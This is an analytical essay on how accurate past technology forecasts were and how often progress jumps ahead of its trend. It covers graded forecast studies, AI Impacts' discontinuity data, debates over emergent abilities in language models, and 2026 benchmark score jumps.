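To find out how well the tests work, someone would have to take a large set of old forecasts, record what a reader could have seen about each one at the time, and count how many came true. Researchers have done parts of this, but they mostly recorded the forecaster's method, the field and the time horizon, so their results are more useful for judging the trend test than the other two.

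### The hundred innovations of 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books of professional futurism. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright reported how eight experts from industry and universities had graded the list. Each expert independently gave every forecast one of five marks:

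1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that has come true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true
3. "Not yet": it hasn't happened but still might
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and found that about 45% were. This threshold is strict. If seven experts answer "Okay" and one answers "Not yet", the average is 2.125, so the forecast fails even though seven of the eight think it came true.

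The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He suggests that computing was already clearly becoming more capable and cheaper by 1967, and he advises forecasters to look for similar trends today.

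That is some support for the trend test, but there are other possible explanations. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" was easier to satisfy than the forecast of months of human hibernation. The hundred forecasts covered nine fields, an average of only eleven each, so 80% could mean nine out of eleven. An economist who looked back at the book also pointed out that anyone who had projected the pace of progress in materials, transport and medicine forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Computing may have been predictable mainly because its trend continued, which nobody could be sure of in 1967.

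Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They may have meant only that most of the items had a good chance, but Muehlhauser leans towards thinking they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen. He cites a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have given the items on the main list a higher chance than that. If Muehlhauser's reading is correct, their forecasts came true about half as often as they expected.

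### Method and time horizon

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at nine attributes that might affect accuracy, including the forecaster's method. The project covered 300 forecasts, according to *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts better than long-range ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the hit rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for eleven years or more.

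A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, if someone predicted in 1990 that a device would arrive in 2000, the forecast was a hit if the device arrived between 1997 and 2003. Longer forecasts did worse even though they had wider windows under this rule.

Fye and colleagues also counted forecasts as correct if the event happened at any time. Expert opinion did best by that measure, so they concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The conclusion about experts is less certain, because they may have predicted events that were more likely to happen.

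Mullins, who had worked on the earlier study, then graded forecasts of ten years or more for Open Philanthropy. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. Of the 435 forecasts her team could check, 152 (35%) were hits. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Hits | Hit rate | Documents |
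|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 38 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 15 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16% | 1 |

Extrapolation was right three times as often as expert opinion, but this is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so nobody can tell whether the method was poor or only that report. The three documents based on quantitative trends had hit rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, and the lowest is hardly better than the experts' rate. Half of the quantitative forecasts came from a UN report on urban and rural population, which has little to do with technology.

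The choice of documents also affects the overall hit rate. Mullins found that 37% of long-range technology forecasts were hits, more than twice the 14% in the earlier study, although both used the 30% rule. Within her sample, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as forecasts for ten. She also tried to build a statistical model to predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes, but could not.

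Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study, which Open Philanthropy funded. One problem is that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Under the 30% rule, a 1967 forecast that a machine would appear in 2000 is correct only if the machine first appears between about 1990 and 2010. If it appears in 1985, the forecast counts as a miss, even though few people who relied on it would object to the machine arriving early.

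### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more favourable result for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from sources published in the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average grade was 0.76. A statement earned full marks if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested the system it described (readiness level 8), offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally.

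Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems had an average score of 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If both groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 0.4% of samples when half marks count as right, and in 3.5% when they don't. The result agrees with Albright's finding on computing, and Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but none of these studies established why.

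Some of the weapons forecasts contradict each other. For example, one predicts an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another says no ground or air platform will have one. At most one of the two can be right, so the pair's average score can't exceed one half, however good the forecasters were. Such pairs are too few to explain much of the gap between the groups.

The average of 0.76 depends on generous rules, under which a weapon that works gets full marks even if no army has bought it in quantity. Kott and Perconti defend this because they wanted to judge the technology separately from politics, and armies often wait for a war before buying. They made the grading harsher by deleting conditions such as "if research makes enough progress" and treating what was left as a firm prediction. They also published in 2018, so the graders had to judge forecasts for 2020 in advance. The graders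 all worked for the US Army, and some of the forecasts came from a project run by its officers, who may have helped to bring about what they predicted. When Kott and Perconti counted any forecast that pointed to a promising line of research, the score rose to 89%.

The paper compares its result with a smaller study of 18 forecasts about mental health care from 1981. Half of them predicted that something would not happen. Thirteen of the 18 were right thirty years later. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

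### Why Kurzweil scores anything from 7% to 86%

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999, contains many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them in random order, giving the predictions until 2011 to come true. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 27% were true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false, 32% false and 11% unable to classify. Armstrong and colleagues find the combined 42% for true and weakly true impressive because many of the statements were quite specific.

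In 2022 an engineer graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, taken from Wikipedia, and counted only those that had come true as written. He found four out of 59. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

| Grader | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | True or weakly true, leaving out the unclassifiable | 48% |
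| Nine volunteers | 172 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | True only | 27% |
| Engineer | 59 | True as written | 7% |

The three middle rows use the same assessments and differ only in the rule. The difference between 27% and 7% also reflects a different list and grader. The engineer's list included a prediction that robotic legs would let paraplegic people walk by the early 2000s. He marked it wrong because hardly anyone used such devices even in 2022, though he acknowledged that a prototype might have existed. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, experimental use would have been enough for full marks.

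The score also depends on how graders combine their marks. Armstrong later ran a similar exercise on 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Of all the marks volunteers gave, 12% were "true". When the marks for each prediction are averaged first, only three of the 105, or 3%, come out closest to "true". The engineer prefers the second figure, because volunteers could skip predictions and so the easy ones may have collected more marks. But averaging has its own bias, because a prediction needs near-unanimous marks to count as "true". On a scale where 1 is true and 5 is false, two votes for "true" and one for "false" average 2.3, which doesn't round to "true".

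Holden Karnofsky judges these records more favorably. He compared Kurzweil's true and weakly true marks with the false and weakly false ones, and called the record something between "mediocre" and "fine". For predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, he used another group's grades but left out its middle category, which held ambiguous cases and near misses. The engineer replied that a near miss is still a miss. If a forecaster had 20 hits, 20 near misses and 20 clear misses, the hit rate would be 50% if the near misses were left out and 33% if they counted as misses. The engineer also found that some of the "hits" were only claims that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could disprove.

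How strictly to grade a forecast depends on what someone would have done with it. A foundation choosing a field of research could have benefited from a forecast that got the direction right but the date ten years too early, while a company that built a factory on the same forecast could have gone bankrupt. The strict grading is the relevant one for the company, and its scores are low. The engineer graded part of the physicist Michio Kaku's 1997 book *Visions* and gave it 3%. The best score among the well-known futurists he could grade was 10%.

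None of these percentages accounts for how hard the questions were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. That is good judgement, but copying it would not help anyone find the next important technology. To compare forecasters fairly, a grader needs to know how well a simple method would have done on the same questions. Open Philanthropy found that graders could hardly ever work this out for old long-range forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided part of the problem in his study of political experts by having them choose from fixed answers, such as "rise", "fall" or "stay the same", so he knew how often a random guess would be right.

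### Which tests the record supports

The trend test has some support. Forecasts based on quantitative trends did better than expert opinion in both Fye's study and Mullins's, and forecasts about computing, where the trends were clearest, did better than others in several gradings. But the researchers sorted forecasts by the method used to produce them and didn't apply the trend test to each one. The method doesn't settle the result, since an expert's guess can pass the test and a careless extrapolation can fail it. The hindcasts by Nagy, Farmer and their colleagues are more direct evidence, though only for technologies with a usable record of costs.

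Armstrong and colleagues credit Kurzweil's successes to exponential trends in computing, while the engineer blames his failures on extrapolating exponentials everywhere. Some of the failed forecasts would not have passed a trend test. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. He said the annual gain was then almost half a year, but it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it wasn't accelerating.

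Other failed forecasts would have passed a test that looked only at the price trend. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the cost, but people had no use for so many lines.

None of these gradings recorded whether a forecast passed the objections test or the precursor test. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast, which were its method, time frame, field, type of publication, place of origin and the region it was about. She did not record what already existed when the forecast was made or whether the forecaster had answered critics. Kott and Perconti used readiness levels to judge what existed at the end of the forecast period. If they had also recorded the level at the start, they could have checked whether forecasts with stronger precursors came true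 more often.

Albright's best- and worst-rated forecasts hint at what such a study might find. Lasers, business computers and communications satellites all worked by 1967, whereas hibernation had been seen only in animals. But the poorly rated forecast of nuclear mining would also have passed the precursor test, because engineers had dug a crater with a nuclear explosion in 1962. The obvious objection to nuclear mining was radioactive fallout. These few cases come from the two ends of a ranking by outcome, so they can suggest how the tests might work together but not how often they succeed.

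Vague wording makes it hard to study past forecasts properly. RAND's 1964 report predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. It also predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon. Soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's team assumed it had misunderstood the forecast. Of the forecasts the team checked, 41% needed moderate or heavy interpretation.

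They also could not check 43% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of data. If all of those were wrong, the true hit rate would be 20% instead of 35%, and if all were right, it would be 63%. The true rate is probably not near either extreme, but this range is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

People are more likely to remember a forecast that looks right, which adds another bias. In 2014 newspapers praised the predictions that Asimov had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti know of no count of how many were correct. Even a complete count of published forecasts would leave out technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of the whole literature. It would also leave out ideas that people dismissed before publishing them. A hit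 rate can therefore show how often people were wrong to expect a technology, but it misses the technologies they wrongly ruled out.

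## How often progress jumps ahead of its trend

People sometimes rule out a technology because it would need much faster progress than the past trend. Whether that is a good reason depends on how often progress jumps ahead of its trend, which can be learned from records of the technologies themselves but not from records of old forecasts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

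### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. In its own example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. It should now be at 610, but a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken a hundred years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the measure was *y*₀ at the last data point and is *y*₁ now, *T* years have passed, and the past rate was *r* a year, the size of the jump is

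(*y*₁ − *y*₀)/*r* − *T*.

For a trend that grows exponentially, the same formula works on the logarithm of the measure.

How far progress jumps ahead of its trend can depend heavily on which curve the researcher picks for the trend. In the thousand or so years before 1945, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Explosives would have needed about 5,600 more years to reach that power if they had kept improving exponentially, fourfold every thousand years, but three million years if they had kept adding the same amount each year. AI Impacts' figure of about 7,000 years is close to the exponential one.

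The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it and was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing more like a hyperbola that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

AI Impacts therefore also made a subjective judgement of whether each jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside its plausible continuations. The researchers counted 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, of which 39 were over a century, 20 were robust, and 14 were both. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can set records in several overlapping trends, as the Pyramid of Djoser did in three lists of tall structures. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress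 in history*, expects further checking to correct many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

### Famous inventions that did and didn't jump

| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Cost-effectiveness of explosives | No clear gain |
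| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across | 351 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of an object | 227 years |
| Penicillin | Syphilis deaths in the United States | None over ten years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | None over ten years |

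A technology may jump far ahead on one measure without improving on another. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. But a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, while the previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and wore out its barrels, and its shells carried little explosive. Grace suggests that armies could have built such a gun earlier but had no use for it.

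Penicillin shows the opposite. Syphilis deaths fell enormously around the time it arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Among patients who took their treatment, it wasn't much more effective than the drug it replaced. Its advantage was being far less unpleasant, so more people could bear to take it. AI Impacts had no good data on unpleasantness.

Most of the discontinuities were in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Engineers can often make large gains in one feature if they neglect the others, which may explain the difference. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product serves its purpose had two discontinuities in total.

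Some jumps happened because a technology had to cross a threshold before its progress appeared in the record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ocean liners. But aeroplanes needed a range of about 1,600 miles to enter the Atlantic speed record, and by the time they had it they were about four times as fast as the liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record on one day. Missiles crossed a similar threshold in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to beat every aeroplane by a wide margin.

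A jump is often the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed their rate of progress sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump shouldn't expect the old rate to resume.

### How common jumps are

AI Impacts' 14 large, robust jumps give several different base rates, depending on what a reader counts.

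| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one such jump | 32% |
| New data points that were such a jump | 1.4% |
| Such jumps per trend per year, on average | 0.001 |
| Share of a trend's total progress that came from them, on average | 14% |

The figures differ because a trend can contain dozens of data points and run for centuries. For a ten-year forecast of one trend, the yearly rate is the better starting point, and it gives about a 1% chance of a century-sized jump. Starting from 32% would overstate that chance about thirtyfold, because that figure covers all of each trend's history that the researchers examined. The 14% is more useful for estimating how much progress a smooth extrapolation tends to miss, since jumps are rare but large enough to account for a noticeable share of all progress.

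AI Impacts regards these figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in technology generally. The researchers started from developments that they or others suspected of being discontinuous, and offered a bounty for suggestions. Then they chose measures that might show the suspected jump. A random sample of trends would almost certainly contain fewer jumps. However, the researchers examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace also came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't especially looking.

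To get a less selective sample, Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, ranging from roller coasters to radar. After reading about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the sample. He assumed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust jump, which gives four in 50, and rounded this to about 10%. Excluding printing, the big jumps came on average 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. That is roughly 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all, and multiplying by the 10% that do gives about 0.1% a year for one chosen at random.

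This matches AI Impacts' 0.001, but the agreement isn't very strong evidence. The one third is an assumption, and Sempere thinks his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation also pointed out that Sempere counted whole technologies, and one as broad as robotics contains many trends, any of which might jump. A rate per technology should therefore be higher than a rate per trend. Still, both estimates imply that a century-sized jump in a given trend is very unlikely in any given year, but not over a long enough history.

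For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, at perhaps 2% a year if it happens, though he says he didn't do this in a principled way. He raised it partly because he thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity. Other commenters replied that OpenAI had built GPT-3 to test whether an existing trend would continue, and that the trend did continue. One of them imagined a secret project that spent a trillion dollars on a single model when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. Training runs were growing so fast that even this would have put the project only a little under four years ahead of the trend, and hardly anything could have put it a century ahead.

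### The argument against large jumps in AI

Two of AI Impacts' trends were about AI, one in chess and the other in the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. Neither contained a jump of over ten years. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a margin that helped persuade much of the field to adopt neural networks. Its error rate was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two earlier years of results, too few to show much about how surprising AlexNet was.

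Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give Google DeepMind's reasons for thinking large jumps unlikely. They expect general AI capabilities to improve fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. This assumption still allows for sudden progress in calendar time, because research effort could grow very quickly if AI systems took over AI research. DeepMind's safety plan depends on the assumption, because the company intends to find flaws in its safeguards by testing them as models gradually improve.

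Part of DeepMind's argument is about how research works. When thousands of people pursue one goal, they divide it into many smaller problems. If the goal requires solving all of them, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternatives, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and no single one changes it much. As evidence, Shah and colleagues cite the AI Impacts investigation, which they describe as a search for rapid progress on measures people were trying to improve. But people weren't trying to improve every measure it covered. Nobody built the Paris Gun to set an altitude record, for instance. Grace also lists as an open question whether more effort makes jumps rarer. Measures of overall performance had few jumps, which fits DeepMind's argument, but the investigation included only six such trends.

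Shah and colleagues also cite experiments showing that language models' average scores over many tasks are fairly predictable. In one study, researchers extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks to ten times the computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In another, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but most of the reported jumps were under 50 points. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% in one step. They name GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to trip up language models. In both cases, computing power had grown about tenfold or more, so the jump may look sharp only because nobody tested a model in between.

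The objection they find most convincing is that future AI might cross a threshold. For example, once a system could keep a long chain of reasoning coherent, it might gain many abilities at once. They reply that other fields have thresholds too and jumps are still rare in them, so the effect is probably small. But at least three of AI Impacts' ten events involved thresholds: the aeroplane's range, the missile's speed and the critical mass of a nuclear bomb. A forecaster who knows that a technology is approaching a threshold should therefore give a jump a higher chance than the general base rate.

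### Emergent abilities and how researchers score them

The dispute over jumps on single tasks goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Typically, models do no better than chance up to a certain size, and above that size their performance improves sharply.

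In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right 0.6% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Counting only whole answers can therefore make steady improvement per digit look like a sudden jump. Their main evidence, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, is that several such jumps disappear under a metric that gives partial credit.

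*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports how 19 models scored on a test of multi-step reasoning. Scores stayed near zero until the models' training reached about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, then rose sharply. But trends fitted to the weaker models' accuracy at each step correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every step except the last. That step was simple division, which is not considered an emergent ability, so the researchers concluded that errors from the earlier steps had accumulated.

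Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two large multiple-choice exams, the models improved only after their loss fell below a certain level. The same threshold appeared when the researchers used a continuous score, the probability a model gave to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, though only in small models.

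Chance may explain part of the disagreement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had the same data and settings but different random starting points. Depending on the starting point, the ability either rose in a straight line or jumped as the models grew. The models fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, which suggests that each had either learned the key idea or hadn't, and that larger models were more likely to have learned it. Training the largest models many times is too expensive, so the researchers used toy models and larger ones that they had partly reset. If the finding holds for the largest models, a jump in one company's models could be partly luck, and forecasters would do better to estimate the probability of a jump.

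*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden only on a pass-or-fail score. For a forecaster, that depends on what is being forecast. A bank that wants a program to add up its accounts needs every digit of the total to be right, so a jump in correct totals is real for the bank even if accuracy on individual digits improved steadily. Shah and colleagues concede this, and add that researchers may be finding the smooth measure only because they know where to look after a jump.

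### Benchmark scores in 2026

The most striking recent jump came on a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an AI system has to explore each game to find out its rules and goal. People can solve all of them. The table shows how the best score rose on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way.

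| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The score still looked flat in May. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models, both below the March record. Anyone extrapolating from those months would have expected almost no progress by September.

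Yet these jumps are small by AI Impacts' measure. From March to 9 July the record rose by about 2 points a month. Opus 5 then gained 22 points in fifteen days, roughly a year's progress at that rate. By the time of Astra the average rate since March was much higher, so its further 32 points put it only three or four months ahead of a straight line, and behind an exponential curve. Neither jump comes near ten years of progress, and a record of a few months is too short for any jump to be robust. In June the past rate would have been zero, so the formula would have given no answer. Years of past progress are a useful unit for pyramids and ships, but not very useful for a test that is six months old.

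Scores also depend on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second score for Astra, 99.9%, from a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected a comparison that TNW and many others had published between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%.

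That is still a gain of 55 points between one OpenAI flagship and the next, more than most of the jumps Shah and colleagues found. The gain may have been larger with the better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar features had tripled Sol's score. If that put Sol at about 23%, the gain to Astra's 99.9% was about 77 points. DeepMind's claim could still hold, because it is about jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort, and the published results don't show how much more of these went into Astra. But the results do support a caveat in the same paper, that studies of emergence usually keep the surrounding software fixed and so may miss jumps that come from improving it.

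The newest results show that Astra's result wasn't a fluke confined to one company. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. The list doesn't specify the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the 99.9%, so comparing these scores with the 62.7% would be misleading.

The other dramatic rise was on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. The technology site QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on the benchmark's hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98%, which leaves no room to measure further progress. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch replaced the original 50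 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. Some of the gain may come from the corrections, since a flawed problem can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. The two scores also can't show that there was a jump, because a steady climb of between six and seven points a month would have produced the same result.

Meanwhile the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose at about its earlier rate. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's page on Astra lists that model at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The index sped up in 2024 but did not leap in 2026, although ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

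### How a score can leap while the index rises steadily

A score and an index can behave this differently without either being wrong. Suppose that the chance of solving a benchmark's problems depends on a model's general ability *x* along a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *d*)/*s*)).

Here *d* is the ability at which a model solves half the problems, and *s* is larger when the problems vary more in difficulty. In the invented example below, *d* is 160, *s* is 2.5, and ability rises by 15 points a year throughout.

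| Month | Ability | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 150 | 2% |
| 8 | 155 | 12% |
| 12 | 160 | 50% |
| 16 | 165 | 88% |
| 20 | 170 | 98% |

The score rises from 2% to 88% in a year, even though ability improves no faster than before. A benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard has a small *s*, so models fail almost everything and soon afterwards pass almost everything. Scores rise more gradually on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems.

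ARC-AGI-3 seems to have a steep curve for another reason. A system has to explore a game, work out its rules, recognise the goal and plan a route to it, and if it fails at any of these it scores almost nothing. Similarly, limited range kept aeroplanes out of the Atlantic record for years despite their speed. Once a leading model understood a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve the games but need many more moves than people. Scores also depend on the number of moves, so the jump can't be just an effect of pass-or-fail scoring.

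An index also dilutes a change on any single test. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a 62-point rise on one would add only about 1.6 points. Epoch's method is more complex, but combining many tests has a similar effect.

The choice of examples exaggerates the contrast. People who design benchmarks look for tasks that current models can't do, so scores on new benchmarks tend to start near zero, just before the steep part of the curve. People then talk most about the benchmarks on which scores rose sharply. Using ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath to show that AI progress is sudden introduces the same selection bias that led AI Impacts to call its own figures an upper bound.

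The index has a weakness too, because a point on it, unlike a metre or a knot, doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of anything outside the tests. Its straight line therefore depends partly on how Epoch defines the scale. The index is also little help in predicting when AI will be able to do one particular job. A commenter on Sempere's post made a similar complaint about the whole debate, arguing that with enough hindsight someone can find a smooth curve behind almost any development, and that it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to make decisions.

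To anticipate a jump, forecasters need a measure that rises before the score does. For ARC-AGI-3, it might have been the share of games in which a model correctly worked out the rules, including games it lost. ARC Prize had material for this in May, when it reviewed 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, along with the models' reasoning. If that share had been rising from one model to the next while scores stayed below 1%, a forecaster could have extrapolated the trend and expected scores to rise soon.

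## Whether the tests reject real breakthroughs

Few forecasters have an early measure of that kind. Most people who expect a breakthrough have to defend a figure far above the trend, and the trend test seems to rule out any such figure in advance.

### The charge against the trend test

A discontinuity is, by definition, far outside the range that a strict trend test accepts, so a reader who applies such a test will reject every correct forecast of a discontinuity, whatever evidence the forecaster has.

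This argument is valid, and a good overall record doesn't refute it. If roughly one trend in a thousand has a century-sized jump in a given year, as AI Impacts found, a reader who always predicted no jump would be right 99.9% of the time and miss every jump. Replacing the strict limit with a probability helps less than it might seem, because Farmer and Lafond's error ranges depend on how much a technology has fluctuated in the past, so a record without jumps makes a jump look almost impossible. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the median is about one in 3.5 million.

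The objections and precursor tests might make up for this, depending on what a reader could have known at the time. We can compare two announcements from the 1980s: high-temperature superconductivity, which was real, and cold fusion, which wasn't. Both involved cheap laboratory experiments with results far off the trend, which other laboratories could check within months. The comparison gives no success rate, because anyone who picks such a pair already knows how both turned out.

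### Superconductors before 1986

A superconductor loses all its electrical resistance below a certain temperature, which physicists give in kelvins (K), or degrees Celsius above absolute zero. The highest known temperature for any superconductor rose from about 4 K in 1911 to 23.3 K in 1973, or about 0.3 K a year, and then stayed there for thirteen years.

Suppose that in 1985 someone had forecast a material that would superconduct above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, within five years. The 1987 Nobel Prize press release calls liquid nitrogen considerably cheaper and easier to handle than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. At the old rate, the record temperature would have reached 77 K in the mid-twenty-second century. A trend line fitted to the years since 1973 would never have reached it. The forecast fails the trend test.

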